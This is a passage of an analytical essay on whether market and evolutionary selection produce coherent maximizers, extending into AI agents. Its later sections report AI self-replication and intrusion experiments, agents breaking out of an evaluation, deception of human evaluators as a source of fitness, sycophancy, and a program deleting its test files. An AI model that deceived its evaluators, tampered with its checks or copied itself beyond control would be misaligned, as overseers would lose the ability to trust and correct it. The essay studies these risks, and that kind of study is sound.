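`log(r_i / r_j) = log(r_i0 / r_j0) + t × (s_i − s_j) + Σ_k (n_k − t × p_k) × log(q_ik / q_jk)`

Here `p_k` is the true probability of event `k`, `q_ik` is the probability that trader `i` assigns to it, and `n_k` is the number of times it has happened. The first term on the right is the head start that one trader had. The second is a steady drift towards the trader with the higher survival index `s`. The last is luck, which is zero if every event has happened exactly as often as its probability implies. The survival index is:

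`s_i = log(β_i) − Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_ik)`

`β_i` is the trader's discount factor. The sum is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's beliefs, which is zero if the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. In the example, it is 0 for the accurate trader and 0.02 for the other. If A happens 60 times in 100 periods, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 88%. If A happens only 55 times, bad luck keeps it at about 50%. But drift grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, so the trader with the higher index eventually wins, though it may take a long time.

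The result holds well beyond this example. Traders with correct beliefs end up with the wealth when markets are complete, the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and all traders are equally patient. Prices then match the true probabilities. In the simple model, wealth moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule shifts probability between rival theories. If no trader has correct beliefs, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with the wealth, and prices stay wrong.

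This selection is strong, but it doesn't select for coherence, because every trader in the model, including the losers, is an expected-utility maximizer. The trader who believes 0.5 is consistent and still vanishes. Blume and Easley also show that any series of forecasts fits some coherent set of beliefs, so coherence doesn't limit how wrong a trader can be. Under the same conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it survives.

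A study by Condie (2008), which Blume and Easley describe, comes closer to testing coherence. It adds traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the ones that are worst for it, which violates the independence condition of expected utility. When the economy's total resources are uncertain and the true probabilities lie inside that range, expected-utility traders with correct beliefs drive these traders out. When total resources are certain, the worst-case traders can survive but do not affect prices. This supports the maximizer prediction, but only for one kind of departure from expected utility and only against rivals who know the true probabilities.

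### The fastest-growing rule

A market responds to what traders do, whatever their reasons, so Blume and Easley also consider traders who follow arbitrary rules for saving and betting, with no preferences behind them. If one rule has the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, the trader who uses it ends up with all the wealth. Among traders who save at the same rate, the winning rule is to divide money between events in proportion to their true probabilities. This is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly's 1956 work on betting.

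The Kelly rule maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Maximizing average wealth instead can bankrupt a trader. Suppose both securities cost 0.5, A still has a probability of 0.6, and nobody consumes anything. A Kelly bettor puts 60% on A and 40% on B, so it gains 20% when A happens and loses 20% when B happens. A trader who wants the highest expected wealth puts everything on A, because each unit bet on A returns 1.2 on average. After ten periods, this trader's expected wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth, compared with 1.5 times for the Kelly bettor. But it has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left, even though its beliefs are accurate and its preferences are consistent. The survival index doesn't apply to such a trader, because the theorem assumes that traders will give up almost anything to avoid having nothing to consume.

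Cautious maximizers can lose too. At the same prices, an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs and a fairly strong aversion to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, where the Kelly bettor's is 1) would put about 55% on A. A rival might put 59% on A when A is listed first and 61% when A is listed second. No consistent preference fits that behaviour, because the order doesn't affect the payoffs. If both save the same share of their wealth, the maximizer falls behind the Kelly bettor by about 0.5% a period, while the rival falls behind by about 0.02%. The inconsistent rival therefore ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth.

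Blume and Easley state the general result that traders with rational rules can lose to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. This doesn't contradict their finding about the survival index, because traders in that setting also choose how much to save, which can make up for dividing their money cautiously. In both cases, inconsistency hurts traders only as much as it slows the growth of their wealth, and in this example consistent caution slows that growth about 25 times more than inconsistency does.

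Similar arithmetic appears in biology. *To maximize or randomize?* describes a model by Brennan and Lo in which each individual makes one choice and everyone in a generation faces the same conditions. Suppose animals can nest in a valley, which is better in most years, or on a hill, which is safe from floods. A lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first bad flood, while one whose members choose at random in suitable proportions survives. Selection therefore favours the lineage that randomizes, even though its members on the hill make the worse bet for themselves.

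### When accurate traders lose

A trader with less accurate beliefs can still win by being more patient. If the accurate trader in the first example has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken trader has one of 0.98, their survival indices are −0.051 and −0.040. The mistaken trader's index is higher, so that trader eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the price of A settles at 0.5.

Accurate traders can also lose if nobody sells the bet they need. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders save by buying a single asset that doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other expects the asset to triple it. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader can't profit from the mistake because no security pays out when the optimist is wrong. Within ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to less than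 2%. In a more complicated version, adding the missing security makes the optimist's share shrink toward zero instead. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example, so it shows that a trader with wrong beliefs can win, but not how often this happens.

In a growing economy, the market can also select against a trader with accurate beliefs. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a trader who knows the economy's true growth rate competing with one who misjudges it. If both are more averse to risk than a Kelly bettor, a moderate optimist eventually holds nearly all the wealth. The accurate trader invests too cautiously for its wealth to grow as fast as possible, while the optimist's mistake offsets some of its own caution. With the paper's illustrative 12% growth and 18% volatility, and a risk aversion of 2, the optimist wins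 if it expects growth between 12% and about 18.5%. Pessimists and more extreme optimists lose. Even a trader who is losing nearly all its share of the wealth can affect prices for a long time, because it may bet heavily on rare disasters that strongly influence what assets are worth today.

The most direct challenge to Friedman is Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), which models a firm whose earnings fluctuate and which closes when its capital runs out. They define a profit maximizer as a firm that maximizes the expected sum of its payouts to owners, counting later payouts for less. Its best policy is to build up capital to a certain level and pay out everything above it, because beyond that level another dollar is worth more to the owners paid out than kept in the firm. The firm's capital therefore never exceeds that level, and Dutta and Radner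 prove that losses eventually exhaust it with probability 1 and that the firm's expected lifetime is finite.

A firm that pays its owners less can last forever. If it earns `m` a year on average, pays out a fixed `w` that is less than `m`, and starts with capital `y`, its chance of never failing is:

`1 − exp(−2 × (m − w) × y / v)`

where `v` is the variance of its yearly earnings. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and starts with $10 million. If it pays out $800,000 a year, it has a 63% chance of surviving forever. If it pays out $500,000, the chance is 92%. The maximizer hasn't made a mistake, since its owners wanted the money early and got it. Survival just wasn't its goal.

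Dutta and Radner argue that firms that don't maximize profit can still attract investors, which Friedman's defenders might deny. If firms differ in productivity, an unusually productive one can pay investors the market return and still build up reserves. Profit maximizers then shrink to a negligible share of surviving firms, even if new maximizers arrive in every period. The selection argument holds only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, so that investors have no reason to accept a lower return. Even then, the maximizers they fund eventually fail. Software is closer to this exception than factories are, because anyone with a program's files can copy it in seconds, though its customers and reputation are harder to copy.

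*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), also by Blume and Easley, gives Friedman's claim more support. In its model, selection favours profit maximizers if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, although the economy as a whole need not become efficient. If firms can attract outside investment, the claim may fail.

### Does inconsistency bankrupt an agent?

None of these models includes a money pump. In the standard example, a single trader charges a dollar for each swap, and the example depends heavily on that trader having no competition. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates this with someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life. They value the apple at $10 million but pay the normal price, because sellers compete. If they think that only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge them a fortune.

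He works through a money pump for a consumer who is inconsistent over time. She has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Each day she gives all later consumption half the weight of that day's consumption, but on the first day she wrongly expects that she will weight the second and third days equally once the second day comes.

On the first day, a monopolist offers to swap her 3, 2 and 1 units for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46. She accepts because she likes the even split between the later days. On the second day she again wants more now, so she accepts 1.84 that day and 0.92 the next. She ends up with less on every day and has lost about 5% of what she had. If dealers compete, they undercut one another until they exchange units one for one. She then moves from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 and back again, so she loses nothing even though her preferences are just as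 inconsistent.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version of this. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The theorem allows her any beliefs about her own future behaviour, but it assumes her preferences can be separated by time period, so it doesn't settle the case of a shard-like buyer, whose drives depend on context. Competition would probably help that buyer too, since rival traders could undercut the dollar fee until it covered only the cost of a swap.

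Real swaps have costs, and a buyer who kept repeating the same cycle of swaps would keep paying them. Yariv and Laibson (2004) consider such costs in an earlier version of the paper and find that money pumps are then plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour. Laibson's consumer escapes even the monopolist if she knows she will want more on the second day, because she can see where the first trade leads. An agent can therefore protect itself by predicting its own inconsistency, even if it remains inconsistent.

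Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Suppose the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. After trading at fair prices, she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1, which is worse than what she started with by her own standards on each of the three days. But she still has 6 units in total, so a process that selects on wealth would not select against her. Laibson also describes a printer that costs $30 and uses $2,400 worth of ink over four years. Sellers can profit from such hidden costs even in competitive markets, and they gain nothing by educating their customers. Those customers lose money, but a perfectly consistent buyer could also overlook the price of ink.

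An agent that always favours the present may still lose wealth relative to others because it saves too little. A consistent agent that saved equally little would lose just as much, so this is selection against impatience rather than inconsistency.

### Animals that choose in circles

Natural selection has acted on animals for much longer than markets have acted on firms, so if selection reliably produced consistent choices, animals should make them. Many do. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms choose food as if maximizing utility, and lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in human and animal data.

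However, the best strategy can sometimes produce circular choices. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows this for an animal whose other options act as insurance against a run of bad luck. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows it for an animal that simply maximizes its rate of food gain. The second result depends on the current options being a clue to what will be available soon, and on some options taking longer to handle than others.

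The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains the idea with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Invented numbers show how a cycle can arise. She earns $10,000 from a cottage in one month, $18,000 from a flat in two months and $24,000 from a villa in three. Cottages and villas are rare, but whenever one flat is for sale, more will follow. If there are no flats, she can earn $5,000 a month from odd jobs.

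- **Cottage or flat:** she takes the cottage. With half a flat's profit for the second month, she makes $19,000 in two months, compared with $18,000 from the flat.
- **Flat or villa:** she takes the flat. At the same monthly rate she makes $27,000 in three months, compared with $24,000 from the villa.
- **Cottage or villa:** she takes the villa. The cottage and two months of odd jobs would bring in only $20,000, compared with $24,000.

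A developer prefers the cottage to the flat, the flat to the villa, and the villa to the cottage. If she forced herself to rank the three consistently, she would earn less in at least one of these situations.

### The best reply for selection

Defenders of selection for coherence can answer that the developer is a maximizer, since she always aims to earn as much as possible per month. Her choices look circular only if we describe them by the names of the houses and leave out what else the market offers. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* gives the same reply to the 2014 paper, arguing that the animals resemble utility maximizers who treat the presence of other options as information. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* similarly argues that an option's value depends on both the option and the state of the chooser.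 A hungry animal and a full one may have good reason to choose differently.

The same reply works for the Kelly rule. A trader who follows it behaves just like a maximizer of the logarithm of wealth, whatever goes on inside it. Defenders don't need a money pump either, because any inconsistency that slows growth even slightly compounds into a large loss. The trader who wavered between 59% and 61% beat a cautious maximizer, but it would lose to a rival that always chose 60%. If such rivals keep appearing and conditions stay the same, the survivors' behaviour should approach that of a growth maximizer.

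This argument is convincing only for behaviour that affects growth, and it favours agents whose goal is growth. An agent that spends its wealth on something else has less to reinvest, so patient rivals who care only about growth will tend to overtake it. For example, a perfectly coherent agent devoted to punctual deliveries could lose to an incoherent one that reinvests more.

The reply also needs a limit, because no behaviour could count as incoherent if defenders may redescribe the options after seeing the choices. The developer passes a fair test, since anyone who knew her profits, her working times and the state of the market could have predicted all three choices. It is less clear that worms would always pass. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a search for doses of three odours that would produce a cycle. At one combination, worms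 reliably preferred the first odour to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The paper traces the cycle to the way single sensory neurons respond to the odours, which gives no reason to think that the worms gain anything by it.

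## How are deployed AI agents actually selected?

AI agents usually own nothing and stay in use as long as someone pays to run them, unlike the traders in economists' models, who own their wealth and drop out when it runs out. The person running an agent pays for a combination of parts from different makers. People currently control nearly all the copying of agents, so the process resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild, although breeders don't always get the traits they want.

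### What gets copied

An AI agent has three main parts: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt, and the surrounding software, which provides tools, memory and permission to act. People copy and change these parts separately.

Developers copy weights exactly, so everyone who uses the same version of a model runs the same weights. A popular model has more running copies but no more variety. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime. If a firm's agent runs on that model and gets better over six months, the improvement must come from the prompt, the software or the work it receives.

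Prompts and software vary much more because any firm can edit them. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), tools, code and policies as things that can persist from one agent to the next. It cites Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. New agents started from the refined version inherit what the old one learned.

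When a firm moves its customer service agent from one developer's model to another's, it will probably keep the prompt, the tools and the customer records. The new agent keeps its predecessor's instructions, but its dispositions come from another company's training run. Habits written into the prompt can survive the switch, but a tendency in the old model's weights, such as ranking options consistently, is lost with those weights. A firm could therefore select prompts for years without making the underlying models any more coherent.

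When a developer replaces its own model, the successor may start with fresh weights and inherit mainly training data, methods and tests. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare this borrowing to bacteria picking up genes from unrelated neighbours. They argue that natural selection explains less as borrowing increases, because there are no longer separate lines of descent for selection to act on.

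### Who decides

The history of GPT-4o, once the main model in ChatGPT, shows that a model can have several selectors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some testers had felt something was off, but it had gone ahead because users in a trial liked the model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after protests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

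OpenAI made all of these decisions, but users influenced them through ratings and complaints. Firms that build on a model can switch to a cheaper one, and regulators can remove a product from a whole country, as Italy's data protection authority did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Consistent preferences played no visible part in any of these cases.

### Breeding or natural selection?

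The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AIs. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions: they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so he expects future AI agents to have selfish tendencies. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that the selfish traits of self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help information spread. In nature, altruism can evolve among relatives or among partners who repay favours, but he thinks neither condition is likely to hold between humans and far more capable AIs. If one developer builds an altruistic AI, a less altruistic rival can outcompete it.

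Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since humans control their reproduction. GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI qualifies, then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

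They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also accept part of Hendrycks's argument, agreeing that AIs could be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent agents could plan their own successors.

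The reply refutes the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone predict selfishness, but it leaves open how well human selectors can steer the outcome. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that competition between companies can lead to outcomes that no company intended.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of its ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody scores the programs, yet parasites, deception and arms races have all appeared among them.

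They warn that AI development is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that humans chose the programming problems in its two tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The system picks agents to modify largely by how well they do on these problems, which makes it a breeder's tool, however inventive its agents become.

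They also argue that farmers select animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect who is in control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds, in its account of the paper, that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of through lucky mutations. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, though, because chess programs only choose moves in a game, while an agent that can write code and spend money has many more ways to get around its operator.

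### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply from the three researchers. Boudry continued the argument on his blog. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

One dispute is about whether it matters that many different people and organizations select AIs. Müller and colleagues argued in April that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners created the old crop varieties and breeds, often without a deliberate plan. Boudry argues that many people with different tastes are still not a blind force, and that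 their variety should make AIs less likely to all converge on one type.

He is right about variety when buyers want different things, but a thousand separate buyers who want the same thing can select for it as strongly as a single breeder. Low cost is one thing most buyers are likely to want. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, so selection for brevity may be widespread. Competition would favour maximizers in the same way only if most buyers rewarded coherence or something closely linked to it.

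Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs for millennia by looks and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes.

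The comparison understates the problem, because every copy of a model shares any flaw in its weights, unlike a hidden flaw in a single dog. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, they can expect about ten failures.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive, that they are continuing a story in which deception fits, and that they have no stake in the result because their future spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

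That last claim is hard to maintain given his earlier essay, where he argues that deception hurts a model's prospects because developers retrain models that show it. If so, a model's spread depends partly on whether anyone catches it deceiving, and retraining would select more strongly against detectable deception than against hidden deception. The bidders that Ying and colleagues studied also won contracts with statements that the client never checked. If clients in such a market kept rehiring the winners, persuasive false claims would help an agent spread, whether or not it had any interests of its own.

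The most urgent question is how soon AI systems could copy themselves without human control. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and a 2026 experiment in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that neither ability evolved, but argue that such abilities could start uncontrolled evolution. Boudry expects AIs to escape human control at some point, through accident or malice. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but does not think such an escape would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won for good.

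That record may be less reassuring than it looks. Most computer viruses spread without varying, which is why Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case of natural selection. If self-copying agents did vary, imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The April paper makes this point, and Boudry accepts it.

Breaking out of a test is also not enough for agents to start evolving. They would have to leave copies that kept running and produced varied copies of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but the evaluator METR reported in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

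Rana and Singh propose checking for this using five conditions they say an evolutionary loop needs: agents that can create new agents, traits that persist, a way for those traits to change, pressure that favours some variants, and access to an environment such as a browser or a cloud service. They want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and tools, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. They also want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. The two self-copying experiments are mainly evidence that agents can create new agents and access an environment. Commercial agents already meet the other three conditions, but people make most of the decisions.

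### Is selfishness the right worry?

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The token market that Pilgrim and colleagues built shows how evolution can cause harm without selfishness. Agents in that market collected payment for quick, mostly wrong answers, which looks selfish, but none of them knew that payment existed. Someone who searched those agents for selfish motives would find none and could miss the problem.

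Selfishness is also different from coherence. An agent could consistently put its users first, or protect itself in one context and ignore its own survival in another. Even if Hendrycks is right about selfish AIs, they may not be coherent maximizers.

Boudry comes closest to connecting the two topics. He says evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across contexts and belong to a coherent self, while current AI systems have narrow goals that depend on context. This resembles the contrast between maximizers and shard-like agents. He thinks millions of rounds of selection in the wild could create AIs with unified drives, but higher intelligence alone won't. Evidence from animals supports this only in part, because natural selection can also favour circular choices.

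He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models, each started for a brief task and then shut down. If future agents are built this way, no individual might last long enough for its preferences to become consistent. Selection could still act on the whole system, as it does on companies.

### A model in which AIs design their successors

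A mathematical model shows that human control over reproduction does not guarantee a good result. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, assumes that each AI program designs its own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. Humans therefore control fitness but not variation. The population changes from one generation to the next according to:

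`y(t+1) = Q × F × y(t)`

Here `y(t)` lists the amount of each program in generation `t`. `F` holds each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power that humans give its successors. `Q` holds the probability that one program designs another. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore places the programs on an endless branching tree, where no program appears twice.

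Fitness can fall in this model, even to zero, if every program designs a slightly worse successor and there are no alternatives. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is ahead by 3 to 2, but after ten it is behind by 3 to 1,024.

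Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee that fitness reaches its highest attainable level. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve each good design even if the program's other successors are worse. The fittest locked lines then outgrow everything else. Without an upper limit on fitness, failed designs can remain a large part of the population, even with locking.

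Harris then splits fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving human evaluators:

`f = f_C + f_D`

If capability and deception evolve independently, the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach. Suppose capability adds at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception adds at most 5. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 10, and one that is also fully deceptive has a fitness of 15. If both lines start at the same size and only copy themselves, the deceptive line is about 58 times as large after ten generations. Humans control all the computing power throughout, but they unintentionally reward deception. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

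Boudry and Friederich offer a possible answer to this model, arguing that if deception built up gradually, designers would have many chances to notice it and select against it. In Harris's model, humans don't respond to what they observe. Its prediction about deception therefore depends on evaluators failing to learn, which is more plausible for rare or well-hidden deception than for flattery that users notice within days. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, strategic competition and the merging of code from different programs.

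The same mathematics would apply to coherence if coherence independently added to fitness, but nobody has shown that it does.

### The experiments and their target

Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market comes closer to pure selection than the other language-model experiments. The table compares it with today's deployed agents and the ecosystem scenario.

| | Market of Pilgrim and colleagues | Deployed agents today | Uncontrolled copying |
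|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit copied** | System prompt only | Weights, prompts and software, often separately | Whole working agents |
| **Source of variation** | Claude rewrites prompts without knowing the payment rule | Engineers and AI tools try to improve the product | Copying errors, or agents that redesign themselves |
| **Selector** | Bankruptcy under a fixed payment rule | Developers, firms, users and regulators | Whatever keeps copies running |
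| **Speed** | 25 rounds, with about one or two of 20 agents replaced per round | Minutes for a prompt, often months for a new model | Possibly as fast as computers can copy files |
| **Independent lineages** | 20 founding prompts per run, with an average of 5.1 left in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market | Many prompts but few base models, which reduces the effective population size | Unknown |

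Boudry and Friederich argue that people currently control which AI systems get copied. As long as that is true, the most relevant experiments are those in which someone scores, buys or breeds agents. Their results apply to real markets only to the extent that the simulated buyers reward what real buyers reward. Pilgrim and colleagues intend their market to represent firms that try different prompts, drop the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well. But engineers usually have a goal in mind when they rewrite a prompt, whereas Claude rewrote the prompts in this market without one. Experiments that combine selection with deliberate revision, such as *Economy of Minds*, are closer to how firms work, but they make the effect of selection harder to isolate.

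If Müller and colleagues are right about a slide towards an ecosystem, simulations like Tierra become more relevant, even though their programs are far simpler than language models. In Tierra, a program can spread by copying itself faster or by exploiting its neighbours. Agents in the simulated market can do neither, because outside software does all the copying and the agents never interact. A run of that market could end with perfectly honest arithmetic and still provide no evidence about what agents would become if they had to keep themselves running.

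## What does a fixed fitness function build into the result?

In most simulated selection experiments, the experimenter chooses a score before the first run and never changes it. Agents that survive under a fixed score will look like maximizers of that score, almost regardless of how they work internally. Traits that the score leaves out can also change if they are linked to traits it includes.

### Imposed and emergent fitness

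*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two common ways to run evolution on a computer. In one, the researcher writes a fitness function and breeds from the top scorers. In the other, used in Tierra, there is no explicit fitness function, and digital organisms persist if they copy themselves. Some organisms in Tierra are parasites that run their neighbours' copying code. They do well when those neighbours are common and badly when they are rare, so the success of the same behaviour changes with the population.

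Pilgrim and colleagues write that selection emerges from market dynamics, but they also call their design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The second description fits better because the payment for an answer and the price of a token never change, and the agents don't trade with one another. An agent that writes 160 tokens per answer in the token market loses 60 units a round whether its rivals write 50 tokens or 500. Its rivals affect only its chance of being among the five agents that can become parents. In a real market, rivals with lower costs could cut their prices, and customers could stop paying for wrong answers.

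Many experiments fall between these two types. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, a player's payoff depends on what the rest of the group does, but the rules stay the same for all 2,000 generations. Removing the score doesn't guarantee that new niches will keep appearing.

### Why a fixed score tends to produce maximizers

A score is a single number, so it ranks all possible behaviours in one consistent order. Selection moves the population up that order, and the survivors' choices become consistent because the ranking is.

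In the example of the buyer with three suppliers, suppose each agent has a fixed choice for each pair: cheap or reliable, reliable or fast, and fast or cheap. Two of the eight possible kinds of agent have circular preferences, so they make up a quarter of the population if the experimenter starts with equal numbers of each kind. Now suppose that choosing the cheap supplier always scores 10 points, the reliable one 6 and the fast one 0. Only one kind of agent makes the higher-scoring choice every time, and its preferences are consistent. After enough rounds it makes up nearly the whole population, and the experimenter could report that competition eliminates circular preferences.

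But suppose the choice between fast and cheap always comes up just before a deadline, when fast delivery scores 15 points. The best agent now picks cheap over reliable, reliable over fast, and fast over cheap, so the same experiment would end with a population that chooses in a circle. As with the property developer, a defender could redescribe the options and call these agents consistent. Either way, the experimenter determined the outcome by choosing the scores, so we can learn little from it about competition where no such scores exist.

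*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a formal version of this point. In its model, an agent sometimes has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent starts in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether it completed the task. The more copies of an agent choose the task, the faster that agent's lineage grows, so selection favours agents that always choose it. This holds whatever objectives the designers gave the agents, because selection acts only on what agents do. An agent that cares only about the task would do as well as one that wants to please its evaluator or one that follows a simple instruction to finish every job, so their survival can't show which of them has a goal.

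A fixed fitness function guarantees consistency only in choices that affect the score, as Homma and Takezawa's evolved gamblers illustrate. An experimenter can therefore learn more by testing the survivors on choices that didn't affect their scores. If agents selected for good arithmetic also became more consistent in choosing suppliers, the ranking built into the score couldn't explain the change, although a link between the two traits could.

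### Scores that miss their purpose

A population can also score highly without having the trait the score was meant to measure. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers, including several cases of this.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead, and some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

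Another team wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get a perfect score by doing the opposite of whatever had just been rewarded. The researchers fixed the problem by randomizing the order.

The third case involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files. The test then had nothing to compare outputs with, so it gave every program in the population a perfect score.

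A high score under one fixed rule is weak evidence that an agent has a goal it would pursue elsewhere. All three populations scored very well, but a falling creature would presumably lie still for the rest of a longer trial, and the food-and-poison networks would fail as soon as the order changed. Lehman and colleagues picked their anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen, but they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

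More selection doesn't close the gap between a fixed score and real outcomes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, even as their measured performance improves. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. A simulation with one fixed score has no separate real outcome, so it can't make that correction.

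### Traits that the score leaves out

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though wrong answers cost nothing, because it was linked to token use. Biologists have an equation for such correlated traits, the multivariate breeder's equation. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used it in 1983 to separate selection on a trait itself from selection on traits linked to it:

`R = G × β`

`R` lists how much the average of each trait changes after a round of selection. `β`, the selection gradient, lists how strongly each trait affects fitness when the other traits stay the same. `G` describes how much the traits vary in ways that offspring inherit, and how far they vary together. For token use (`t`) and accuracy (`a`), the equation becomes:

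`R_t = G_tt × β_t + G_ta × β_a`

`R_a = G_ta × β_t + G_aa × β_a`

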